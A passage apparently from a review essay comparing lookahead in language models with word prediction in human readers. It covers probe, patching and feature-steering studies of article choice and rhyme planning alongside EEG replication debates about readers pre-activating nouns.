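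The models and data were also very different. Rofin and colleagues trained a model with four narrow layers for 1,000 steps, while Wu and colleagues trained one with twelve much wider layers for about 9,000 steps on passages from the web. Neither group tested both ways of blocking the gradient on the same model, so it is unclear how much each difference affected the results. The smaller gap is the better guide to how much language models depend on deliberate preparation, because it comes from the less disruptive block and the larger model.

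### Lookahead without pre-caching

Retraining a large model several times is too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They took about 14,600 features from an existing dictionary of directions in its hidden states. For each one, they found texts where the feature was especially strong, removed it at that position and measured how much the model's output distributions changed. They then calculated

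Q = total change in later predictions ÷ change in the immediate prediction

A high Q suggests that a feature is pre-cached, and a low Q suggests that it is direct. A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011, so removing it affected the immediate prediction about 90 times as much as the later predictions combined. A feature for class and method definitions in computer code had the highest Q, about 13,700. Features for code and formatting were especially common among those with the highest and lowest Q.

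Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps from Gemma 2's hidden states to tokens up to five places further ahead, much as Pal and colleagues had done with GPT-J. They compared the directions these maps relied on most with the direction of each feature. At every distance tested, the maps relied less on features with a high Q, the opposite of what would be expected if lookahead came from pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

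The evidence about the general tendency is good but has some limits. Q describes what a feature does in the finished model, which may differ from the reason training created it. The maps were linear, so they might have missed information encoded nonlinearly. A negative correlation across thousands of features also does not rule out a few pre-cached features that represent particular upcoming words.

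The severe damage from blocking pre-caching in the children's stories is compatible with the finding that pre-caching contributes little to lookahead in Gemma 2, because what a model stores for later need not be about later words. In the task with the random tokens, the model needed to store that the previous token had been "A". While reading "the boy will eat the cake", a model might record at "boy" that the subject is a single male child, so that it can choose "he" in the next sentence. That information would be useful later without revealing which words were coming. Conversely, a probe for the next few words can do well using the topic and grammar of the current phrase, which the model needs anyway for its next prediction.

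A breadcrumb feature can also represent a specific later word. Sometimes the next token depends on the one after it, as with the choice between "a" and "an". In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), a probe like the Future Lens included the word after the article in its top five predictions about 90% of the time at this choice, far more often than at random positions. The model has an immediate reason to represent that word, so it can do so without pre-caching.

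### How far ahead the information reaches

Two projects from 2025 looked more than a few tokens ahead. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the whole next paragraph from the hidden states at the break before it. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and about 10 million paragraphs it had generated. In one method, they copied the hidden states from the break into a blank prompt and let the model continue. In the other, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to an embedding of the next paragraph, which a separate system turned into text.

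They scored each result by its similarity to the original paragraph, with 1 for identical texts. Text continued from the copied states scored 0.43, and text produced with the linear map scored 0.55. For comparison, text generated from a blank prompt scored 0.20, and text generated from the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50. When the model generated the paragraph again from all the preceding text, the result scored 0.82. The hidden states at the break were therefore roughly as informative about the paragraph as its first five tokens.

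The linear map was much better at recovering the subject than the details. An AI judge rated 76% of its paragraphs as at least related in subject to the original, but only 3% as sharing details with some supporting facts. The copied states scored 43% on subject and 15% on details. Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the entire text from the hidden states just before the model started writing. The outline usually had the right general subject but got little else right.

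The information about the next paragraph also appeared late. In Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of the model Rofin and colleagues used, the similarity between the generated text and the second paragraph was 0.12 for states copied before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. This is what breadcrumbs would predict. Representing Mayan architecture doesn't help the model predict the next token while it is finishing a paragraph about blockchain, but it becomes useful at the break, where the next token begins the paragraph on architecture.

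Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful enough probe might use correlations in the text to infer a plan that the model does not have. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem by not training a probe to predict later words. They compressed all the hidden states from the beginning of a text into a single code from a limited set, and did the same for the final hidden state at each later position. They counted how often each pair of codes occurred together to estimate how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other.

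How far ahead the hidden states carried information about upcoming tokens depended on the task. For sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. In a path-finding task, the model received a list of connections between numbered points and had to write a route from point 1 to point 2. The information stayed high for later points on the route. On short routes, the hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as they might if the model worked backwards from the goal. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also suggest a simpler partial explanation, that the list of connections leaves less uncertainty about the final step.

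Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no points with either. When the model wrote one correct route, its earlier hidden states shared more information with the other correct route than with the decoy. They shared 7.6 times as much on short routes, where the model was right 92% of the time, and 1.45 times as much on long ones, where it was right 60% of the time. The model had apparently identified both correct routes before writing one, at least on the easier puzzles. This somewhat resembles the account of human prediction in which a reader keeps several candidate words active, although a route through a list of points is very different from an ordinary sentence.

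These results fit the view that models look ahead about as far as predicting the next token requires. Choosing the first step of a route requires information about whether that step leads to the goal, whereas the next word of a sentence often depends mostly on local grammar. But the method cannot show why two sets of hidden states share information. The model may have been preparing for the later set when it computed the earlier one, or both sets may reflect the same list of connections. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use the method only to compare positions and tasks, not as a direct measure of planning.

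### The parallel with brain recordings

Brain researchers face nearly the same problem. Schönmann and colleagues found that dependencies within the stimulus could explain pre-onset encoding. A probe on a language model can use the same regularities to decode "Holmes" from a hidden state that encodes only "Sherlock". Decoding a later word from a brain or a model therefore doesn't show that either had anticipated it.

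Brain researchers address this problem by comparing results with a passive baseline, which would work for models too. Pal and colleagues included a simple baseline based on counts of which token follows which, but a hidden state reflects much more than one preceding token. A stricter test would train the same probe on the fixed embeddings of the last ten or twenty words, before any layer of the model had processed them. Only better performance on hidden states than on these embeddings would suggest that the model's own computation had added information about the later word.

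Breadcrumbs differ somewhat from stimulus dependencies, however, because they are by-products of predicting the next token, which a language model certainly does. Stimulus dependencies can appear even in a sound recording, which predicts nothing. The dispute about models is whether they anticipate words beyond the next one, while for recordings of natural listening it is whether the brain represents even the next word in advance. Someone who explains a result by breadcrumbs therefore accepts more of the idea of anticipation than someone who explains it by stimulus dependencies, especially where the next token depends on a later word.

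The available remedies also differ between models and people. Wu and colleagues could remove the training signal that rewards preparing for later words, train the model again and see what it lost. Researchers cannot raise a person whose brain never learns to prepare this way, so they have to control what people read or hear instead. But retraining measures only the total value of preparation and cannot show whether a particular feature represents "cake". To test that, researchers have to change the feature in a trained model and see whether a different word follows, as they have since done with articles and rhymes.

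## Choosing between "a" and "an" for a noun still to come

English speakers say "a kite" but "an airplane" because the choice of article depends on the sound of the next word. Researchers can use this rule to give people and language models similar tests. If a reader already expects "kite", the word "an" should be slightly harder to process, even though "a" and "an" mean the same thing. If a model already represents "accountant" as an upcoming word, it should write "an" first. Psychologists still disagree about the human results. The results from models are newer and clearer but come from a somewhat different task.

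### How readers respond to an unexpected article

In 2005 Katherine DeLong, Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas recorded EEG from 32 people who read 80 sentences at two words per second. One sentence began "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly" and continued with either "a kite" or "an airplane". In a cloze task, 86% of people continued this fragment with "a". When the fragment included the "a", 89% continued it with "kite".

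Nouns with a higher cloze probability produced a smaller N400, but this might only mean that "kite" is easier than "airplane" to fit into the sentence. The articles are more revealing, because "an" fits a sentence about a breezy day just as well as "a". DeLong and colleagues found that the N400 to the articles also shrank as their cloze probability rose. They concluded that readers pre-activate specific nouns, along with information about whether they begin with a vowel sound, and pre-activate more probable nouns more strongly.

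The study had 766 citations by 2018, but its statistical evidence was weak. Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, explain that the original analysis sorted the words into ten groups by cloze probability, averaged the brain responses within each group, and correlated those averages with cloze probability. The lowest group contained 37.5% of the data and the highest only about 4%, but the correlation gave both equal weight. At one central electrode, the correlation for articles was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.92.

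Nieuwland and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine British laboratories, using the same sentences with small changes for British readers. Each laboratory tested at least as many people as the original study, and the final analysis included 334. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two analyses, one that copied the original and one that used every individual response and allowed for differences between readers and between sentences.

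In the copied analysis, none of the nine laboratories found the expected correlation for articles at the central and rear electrodes, where the original study had found it. Six found it for nouns. The table shows the results of the other analysis, as the change in voltage (in microvolts) between a cloze probability of 0% and one of 100%. Nieuwland and colleagues estimated the original study's values from its published graphs.

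| Study | Articles | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| DeLong and colleagues, 32 readers | About 1.25 | About 3.75 |
| Nieuwland and colleagues, 334 readers | 0.29 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.67) | 2.22 (95% interval 1.76 to 2.69) |

The article effect was 0.29 microvolts, less than a quarter of the original estimate, and was not significant (p = 0.13). Even that may be too high, because Nieuwland and colleagues found a difference of 0.16 microvolts before the article appeared, which can't have been a response to it. When they corrected for the voltage over the half-second before the article, the effect fell to 0.14 microvolts.

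The readers did know the rule, since their brains responded clearly to errors such as "an kite" in a second experiment in the same session. They apparently noticed a mismatch once they had read both the article and the noun, but showed little sign of noticing when an article clashed with a noun they only expected.

### Replies and reanalyses

DeLong and colleagues objected that their experiment had also included filler sentences, which the replication left out. The omission is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because without fillers every sentence contained an article followed directly by a noun, which should have encouraged readers to predict nouns.

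In a commentary, Yan and colleagues proposed using the logarithm of cloze probability, which amounts to using surprisal. One of their reanalyses of the replication data found a small but significant article effect (p = 0.015). Nieuwland and colleagues replied that the logarithm also strengthens the difference before the article appears (p = 0.058). They added that the result depends on articles that nobody produced in the cloze task, whose true probability is unknown, and that the effect reverses when those articles are excluded.

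The original team, Urbach, DeLong and colleagues, then reanalysed its data in *An exploratory data analysis of word form prediction during word-by-word reading* (2020), combining the 2005 experiment with two later ones for a total of 88 readers and about 12,000 responses to articles. They fitted regressions every 8 milliseconds at 26 places on the scalp, with and without the article's cloze probability. Including cloze probability made little difference to the fit in the 1.5 seconds before the article. Between about 300 and 500 milliseconds after the article, it improved the fit at the back of the head, and more predictable articles went with a slightly more positive voltage, which is what a smaller N400 looks like.

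The timing is consistent with a real response to the article. But these data include the disputed data, and the team already knew the earlier results of all three experiments, which is why they call the analysis exploratory. They also accept that the 2005 correlation could have been a statistical accident and that any effect is relatively small. In their other experiments, they had not found an effect in young adults reading 3.3 words per second or in older adults reading two, both of which are slower than ordinary reading.

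The two sides are now closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Nieuwland and colleagues think the true effect is more likely to be slightly positive than zero, but they reject the claim that readers *routinely* pre-activate the sound of upcoming words. *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* (Copeland and Payne, September 2026) reviews the dispute, describes the effect as clearly small and hard to replicate, and calls for more evidence about the conditions that produce it.

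A small effect need not mean that readers barely anticipate the noun. The word "an" does not rule out "kite", since the sentence could continue with "an old kite". In large collections of English text, only about a third of the words that directly follow "a" or "an" are nouns. A reader who expects "kite" and sees "an" could therefore still expect "kite" to come a word later. The average effect could also be small because only a few readers strongly expect the noun's first sound.

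### Gender as a clue to the noun

In many other languages, articles and adjectives must agree with the gender of the noun, even when other words come between them. Spanish speakers say "una canasta" (a basket) but "un costal" (a sack). If a story leads readers to expect "canasta", "un" rules it out altogether, whereas "an" in the kite sentence still allows "kite" to come later in the phrase. Gender should therefore be a better test of whether people anticipate a particular noun.

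Urbach and colleagues describe the first such experiments, by Nicole Wicha and others. Articles of the wrong gender produced a negative brain response resembling the N400 when a drawing stood in for the noun, but a positive response between about 500 and 700 milliseconds when the noun was a written word.

Dutch results vary too. *Great expectations* (2007) gives the example of "groot kruis" (big cross) and "grote crucifix" (big crucifix), where the adjective's ending depends on the noun's gender. A cross and a crucifix are so similar that the ending provides almost no information about meaning. An early Dutch experiment found that an adjective of the wrong gender produced a positive response. A preregistered replication with 187 people and twice as many items found a small negative response, with only weak statistical evidence that it was real.

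Nicenboim, Vasishth and Roesler (2020), in *Are words pre-activated probabilistically during sentence comprehension?*, tested 120 people with German articles and could not tell whether there was an effect. They then combined their data with public data from the recent replication attempts, including the one from the nine laboratories, and found a very small effect in the expected direction. This is probably the best single reason to think the effect exists, since it does not depend on the 2005 data.

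The reason for the effect is less clear. Fleur, Flecken and colleagues (2020), in *Definitely saw it coming?*, distinguish two explanations. Readers might predict the article as part of a phrase, such as "a kite", and respond when a different article appears. Or they might predict only the noun, and respond because the article makes them revise that prediction. The same question applies to language models, which might store "an accountant" as a single unit.

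Evidence that listeners predict the sound of a word is also shaky. *Can You Hear What's Coming?* (Poulton and Nieuwland, 2022) tested 48 people, more than twice as many as earlier studies, and failed to replicate a brain response that researchers had taken as a sign of such prediction.

### Planning forward and backward

Because a probe can find information that a model never uses, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by its effects. A model plans, on their definition, if it has an internal representation of a later word that meets two conditions:

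- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called. In "an accountant", the article depends on the noun, so both kinds of planning are possible.

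Hanna and Ameisen also show why they don't rely on probes alone. Following an earlier study by Dong and colleagues, they prompted models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The best probes did well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced all the hidden states at that position with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept the original one. They still had access to the earlier words of the prompt, so they may have derived the animal from those words later.

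### Finding the noun inside the model

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in five sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. To find features in these models, they used transcoders. Each layer of a language model contains a small network, called an MLP, that transforms the vector at each position separately. A transcoder is a second network, trained to imitate the MLP using features that people can interpret more easily. If h is the vector that enters the MLP, the transcoder calculates

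z = f(W₁h + b₁)

output ≈ W₂z + b₂

where f is a simple function that turns negative numbers into zero, and training sets the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. The list z has 163,840 entries, one for each feature, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given input. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises or lowers.

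Researchers can then draw a feature circuit, a diagram of how much each active feature directly increases or decreases later features and the scores of the output tokens. The method calculates these effects exactly, but only by holding the attention weights between positions fixed, so it misses any effect a feature has by changing those weights. To check a circuit, they can set a feature to zero or multiply it, add the resulting change to the real MLP's output, and see what the model writes.

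In one example, Qwen-3 14B receives "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The first sentence shows the model what kind of answer to give. At the final "is", the model has active features for accounting. These activate features that raise the scores of "accountant" and of tokens that begin it, such as "acc". Those features activate others that raise the score of "an", and the model writes "an". So the model represents the noun before it writes the article, and that representation helps determine the article.

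### Larger models get "an" right

The full test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 required "a" and 105 required "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen measured recall for each article, which is how often the model chose that article when it was correct. Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had a recall of zero because they always wrote "a". Recall for "an" rose with size among the other three models, but only the one with 14 billion parameters exceeded 0.8.

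When given the correct article, models with more than 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun over 80% of the time, so the medium-sized models' difficulty was in using the noun early enough to choose the article. When the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrongly wrote "a", they had far fewer active features for the noun than when they correctly wrote "an".

To test whether these features matter, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero when a model had chosen correctly. This made the models worse at choosing "an" and had almost no effect on "a". When a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features by five. This made the models, including the medium-sized ones, much better at choosing "an" and again hardly affected "a". Multiplying randomly selected features did not help.

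The difference between the articles makes sense if "a" is the default. English uses "a" more often, so if a model represents only that an article comes next, it will give "a" the higher probability. The noun then needs to affect the choice only when it requires "an". Even then, most of the influence on the output passes through other features, many of which probably indicate only that an article comes next.

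These results could also arise if the direction of the "accountant" feature resembled, by chance, the row for "an" in the readout matrix. Activating the feature would then raise the score of "an" without any intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun's features while holding all other features fixed. Removing the noun's features then did less damage, and multiplying them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "an". In a related test, activating a noun's features in the middle of a children's story often made the model write that noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it.

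These results, like the earlier probe results on "a" and "an", don't require pre-caching, because the noun helps the model predict the next token. The experiments are good evidence that models use a later word to choose an earlier one, but only one word ahead. The same researchers found little planning across a whole line in rhyming couplets.

### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

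Hanna and Ameisen tried three other choices that depend on a later word.

| Choice | Example | Items | How the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" or "are" | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there … (is 1) | 360 | Perfect recall of "is" from 8 billion parameters upwards |
| "el" or "la" | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es … (el pulpo, the octopus) | 411 | Recall of "la" rose with size but never exceeded 0.6 |
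| Chinese measure words | Inside the cage was one … (*zhī*, the measure word for a bird) | 10 | The larger models usually chose a suitable word, but the researchers picked the examples partly for that reason |

The verbs help to answer the objection that a model stores "an accountant" as a single unit, because a model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog left" that way. Removing or multiplying the features for the number changed the choice of "is", much as doing so to the noun's features had changed the choice of "an". Smaller models could do the subtraction but failed to use the answer when choosing the verb, and wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

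In Spanish, the models had far fewer features active for the upcoming noun, and changing those features had little effect on the article. Some of the features responded to the noun's English translation, which has no gender, so they may have lacked the information needed to choose between "el" and "la". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is not very good at languages other than English and Chinese, so a model that is stronger in Spanish might do better.

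For Chinese, they replaced the features for the upcoming noun in one sentence with those from another. The measure word changed to match in 20% to 52% of cases, with larger models generally doing better. Holding the other features fixed reduced the effect by only about half, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. This overlap also complicated Huang and colleagues' study of Chinese readers.

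### Reacting to an article and choosing one

The human and model experiments use the same rule of English, but DeLong's measured readers' responses to an article they were shown, while Qwen-3 had to choose the article itself. The closest human equivalent to Qwen-3's task is speaking. Fluent speakers rarely say "a accountant", so they must usually have some information about the sound of the next word before they say the article. They may not use this information when reading, where a wrong guess about the article matters little.

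A model has much more reason to anticipate articles than a reader does, because every "an" counts towards its loss during training, just as every noun does. People reading normally often skip over articles without looking at them. A reader may therefore strongly expect "kite" and still show only a weak brain response to "an", whereas a model that represents "accountant" but still writes "a" has made a measurable mistake.

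In the human results, a change in cloze probability from 0% to 100% went with an N400 change of 2.22 microvolts for nouns and 0.29 for articles, about an eighth as much. If the N400 depended only on a word's surprisal, the two changes should have been similar. An unexpected noun changes what the sentence means, while an unexpected article is at most a sign that a change is coming. Copeland and Payne describe a simulation that fits this idea. In it, the N400 corresponds to how much a word changes a neural network's hidden state, and an article that matches the expected noun changes that state less than one that doesn't.

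Researchers could run a closer equivalent of the human experiment on Qwen-3 by giving it "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly an" and measuring how much the features for "kite" weaken at "an". Hanna and Ameisen did something similar when they supplied the wrong article and let the models continue. The most accurate models still produced the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time. This shows that the models sometimes keep to a noun despite contrary evidence, but it doesn't show what happens inside them when they process the article.

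Qwen-3 relies on the upcoming noun mainly when that noun requires the rarer "an". If people do the same, most of the small human effect should come from sentences that lead readers to expect a noun beginning with a vowel sound. Researchers could test this with the public data from the nine laboratories, without a new experiment, although such a small effect would be even harder to detect once the sentences were split into two groups.

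In principle, people's predictions should be easier to detect with the Spanish articles "un" and "una" than with "a" and "an", because an article of the wrong gender rules out the expected noun. Qwen-3 shows the opposite pattern, with good results in English and poor ones in Spanish. This isn't yet good evidence of a difference between brains and language models, because the human gender effects are small and inconsistent and Qwen-3's Spanish is weak.

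### Whether the noun has the same code before and after it appears

Hanna and Ameisen report that Qwen-3 seems to plan for an upcoming word with the same features it ordinarily uses to represent that word. For example, it appears to use the same accounting feature when anticipating "accountant" as when processing text about accountants. These features also help cause the model's choice between "a" and "an".

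Their method may make the overlap look greater than it is. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either raised the score of the expected noun or responded most strongly to texts containing that noun. The second criterion favours features that the model also uses when reading the word. However, a feature used only for anticipation could still have met the first criterion, and they found similar features when they searched by hand. The circuit also includes features that promote "acc" as the next piece of text, and these may have more to do with writing the word than with understanding it.

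Researchers have found it hard to identify a shared code in the brain. Azizpour and colleagues found only a brief overlap between activity before and after word onset. Hubbard and Federmeier found some resemblance for expected final words, and Copeland and Payne regard this result as compatible with prediction.

Differences in method may explain much of this contrast between models and brains. Hanna and Ameisen could check whether one feature out of 163,840 was active at both moments. A scalp electrode records the combined activity of a vast number of brain cells, most of which are doing something else. A small shared component could easily go undetected among all the other changes that occur when a word arrives.

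A model's complete hidden states may differ just as much. The hidden state at "is" is used to predict an article, while the one at "accountant" is used to predict whatever follows the noun. A fairer comparison would apply temporal generalisation to Qwen-3. This would mean fitting a linear map from its hidden states at thousands of nouns to the nouns' embeddings, then applying the same map to the hidden state just before the article. If the map failed to recover the noun there even though the "accountant" feature was active, a similar failure in brain recordings would be weak evidence against a shared code. If it succeeded, the test would be a less likely explanation for the difference between the model and the brain.

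## Changing the planned rhyme inside a model

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires looking only one word ahead. Rhyming couplets test whether models look further, because the end of the second line must rhyme with the end of the first. A model could write a plausible line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose a word such as "rabbit" before starting the line and write towards it.

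Changing the hidden state can distinguish these possibilities, which a probe can't do. Suppose researchers weaken the feature for "rabbit" and activate one for "green" before the second line begins. If the model then writes a line that leads naturally to "green", it must be able to use the "green" feature to choose both the last word (forward planning) and the words before it (backward planning).

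How informative the experiment is depends on where researchers change the model's hidden state. Changing it at the last word of the first line is much like giving the model a different first line. Even an improvising model would then end on a different rhyme, because it would look back to a different word. A change at the line break is more informative, since the model could still look back at the original word.

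### Rhymes in Claude

In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the researchers had expected the model to pick its words one by one and look for a rhyme only at the end.

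The researchers examined the model with a cross-layer transcoder, which is like an ordinary transcoder except that each feature can contribute to many later layers. Features for the rhyme sound were active at the end of "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, which the model processes as a separate token, before the model wrote any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words "like a starving" disappeared along with "rabbit". The "rabbit" features had been promoting features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. This is good evidence of backward planning, at least in this couplet.

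The researchers also suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features while activating a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppression could hardly have mattered elsewhere, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break. But "green" could be activated at any token, so its lack of effect elsewhere is more informative.

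In a random sample of 25 poems, activating the "rabbit" or "green" feature made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight ending in "light", activating "green" made the model write "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line makes sense, but the inserted word overrode the rhyme. In another poem, activating "rabbit" led the model to end a line with "a timid hare". This suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word, much as readers who expect "palms" seem to anticipate some of what palms and pines share.

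The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed features in the others, or the model may not always plan. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) points out that the researchers didn't report how strongly they activated the features or how probable the new words were beforehand. Not knowing the earlier probabilities hardly affects the 70% figure, because few poems about moonlight would end in "rabbit" by chance. The strength matters more, because activating a feature strongly enough might make a model do something it would never do on its own.

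*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, tested the same couplet on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in ordinary English and another to turn the description back into a hidden state. The description of the hidden state at the line break mentioned "rabbit" and "habit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then converted both the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states. They added the difference between these two states to the real hidden state at the line break.

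When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, or may be spread over several tokens.

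This is evidence of forward planning in a more capable model, because a change at the line break affected a word several places later. It is weaker evidence of backward planning, because the line with the mouse begins the same way as the line with the rabbit. The edit also replaced the carrots with cheese, so it may have pushed the model towards a scene with a mouse as much as towards a different final word.

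### Couplets in open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on Claude, because its weights are private. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in the Qwen-3 models they had used to study "a" and "an". They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then asked each model they were studying to write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if pairs that shared only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page", are included.

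The feature circuits looked more like improvisation than planning. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model began its second line with little sign of a plan. Partway through, features indicating that the line was nearly over became active. These made the model attend to the end of the first line, where features for the sound "-ayed" were active. Similar features then appeared in the second line and remained active until the model wrote "laid".

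To change the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and activated those from a randomly chosen couplet. The model with 14 billion parameters then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, though it normally rhymes only 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme changed too, but that alone doesn't show that they led up to the new rhyme.

To find out, the researchers removed the last word from the altered line and asked the model to supply it again while they kept pushing it towards the new rhyme. They did the same with the model's original line. If the altered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the altered line than after the original, but it did so about equally often. The results for the larger models slightly favoured backward planning.

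In some couplets, the models did plan a few words ahead. For example, a feature for "night" might become active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in the middle of children's stories, the larger models sometimes produced whole phrases leading up to the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream". These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the effect depended on how strongly the researchers activated them.

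Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected 85 first lines and averaged a model's hidden states at a chosen position. To push the model from "-ick" to "-ain", they calculated

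steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines)

and added the result to the hidden state at one token of a new poem. This represents a whole family of rhymes, whereas the features in Claude represented particular words.

In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did. The words leading up to the rhyme could change as well. In one poem, Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues pushed it towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

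The researchers tested backward planning by removing both the first line and the last word of the second line. For example, the prompt "Soaring above bathed in a golden" doesn't show a model that the line should rhyme with anything. If the model still supplies a word ending in "-ight", the line's wording must make that sound more likely. Every model produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Lines that the models had written under steering made the new sound more likely by about as much as ordinary lines did for their own.

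The two tests of backward planning may disagree because they measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to push the model towards the new rhyme, so the model already had information about which sound to use, and a well-prepared second line could add little. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which made preparation in the second easier to detect.

Their test could also detect things other than planning. An improvising model might extend a line until a rhyming word fit, and the last few words would then favour the rhyme without any planning. The steering vectors may carry some meaning as well as sound, because many poems that end in "-ight" are about night and light. A push towards those subjects would make "light" a likely ending even if the model had no plan to rhyme. Maar and colleagues balanced their training lines so that no single word dominated,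 which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

### Where the rhyme can be read and where it is used

Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line. At the line break, they found a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) investigated this difference in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes to predict the final word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. This advantage grew with model size, from 0.11 in accuracy for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.38 for the largest. These results alone would suggest that the largest models in all three families plan ahead.

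Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run of the same model. For example, the model might process a first line ending in "fright", but with one hidden state taken from its run on the same line ending in "fear". They would then check whether its second line rhymed with "fear". They used five such pairs and generated 20 lines for each. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the hidden states from every layer at a single position.

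| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. Replacing the hidden state at "fright" worked in the model's early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30 of 62. At about the same depth, replacing the hidden state at the line break started to work, and at the best layer it changed the rhyme 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%). The model had apparently copied the rhyme information from "fright" to the line break.

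Ma and Rui traced most of the copying to five attention heads. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head takes its own weighted average of the vectors at earlier positions. When Ma and Rui replaced only what these five heads had copied from the last word to the line break, the rhyme changed 57% of the time, nearly as often as when they replaced the whole hidden state. Replacing what random sets of heads had copied had no effect.

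In the other models, the second line seems to take its rhyme directly from "fright". The hidden state at the line break contains information about the rhyme, probably because the line break attends to the word before it, but replacing that information changes almost nothing.

Patching can also miss information that a model uses if the model has a second copy of that information. Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped it from attending to just one of the last word and the line break, and it did badly only when they blocked both. A model might therefore normally use the line break but use the last word instead when the two disagree.

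It is also unclear whether Gemma 3 27B stores a planned word such as "appear" at the line break, or only the sound of "fear", which it would need for any rhyme. That sound would help the model choose a later word, but it would be a memory of the first line rather than a representation of the later word. Ma and Rui measured only whether the final rhyme changed, so their results don't show whether the model chose the preceding words to lead up to it. They also note that the stored information might influence the rhyme only when researchers insert it.

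### Very small models

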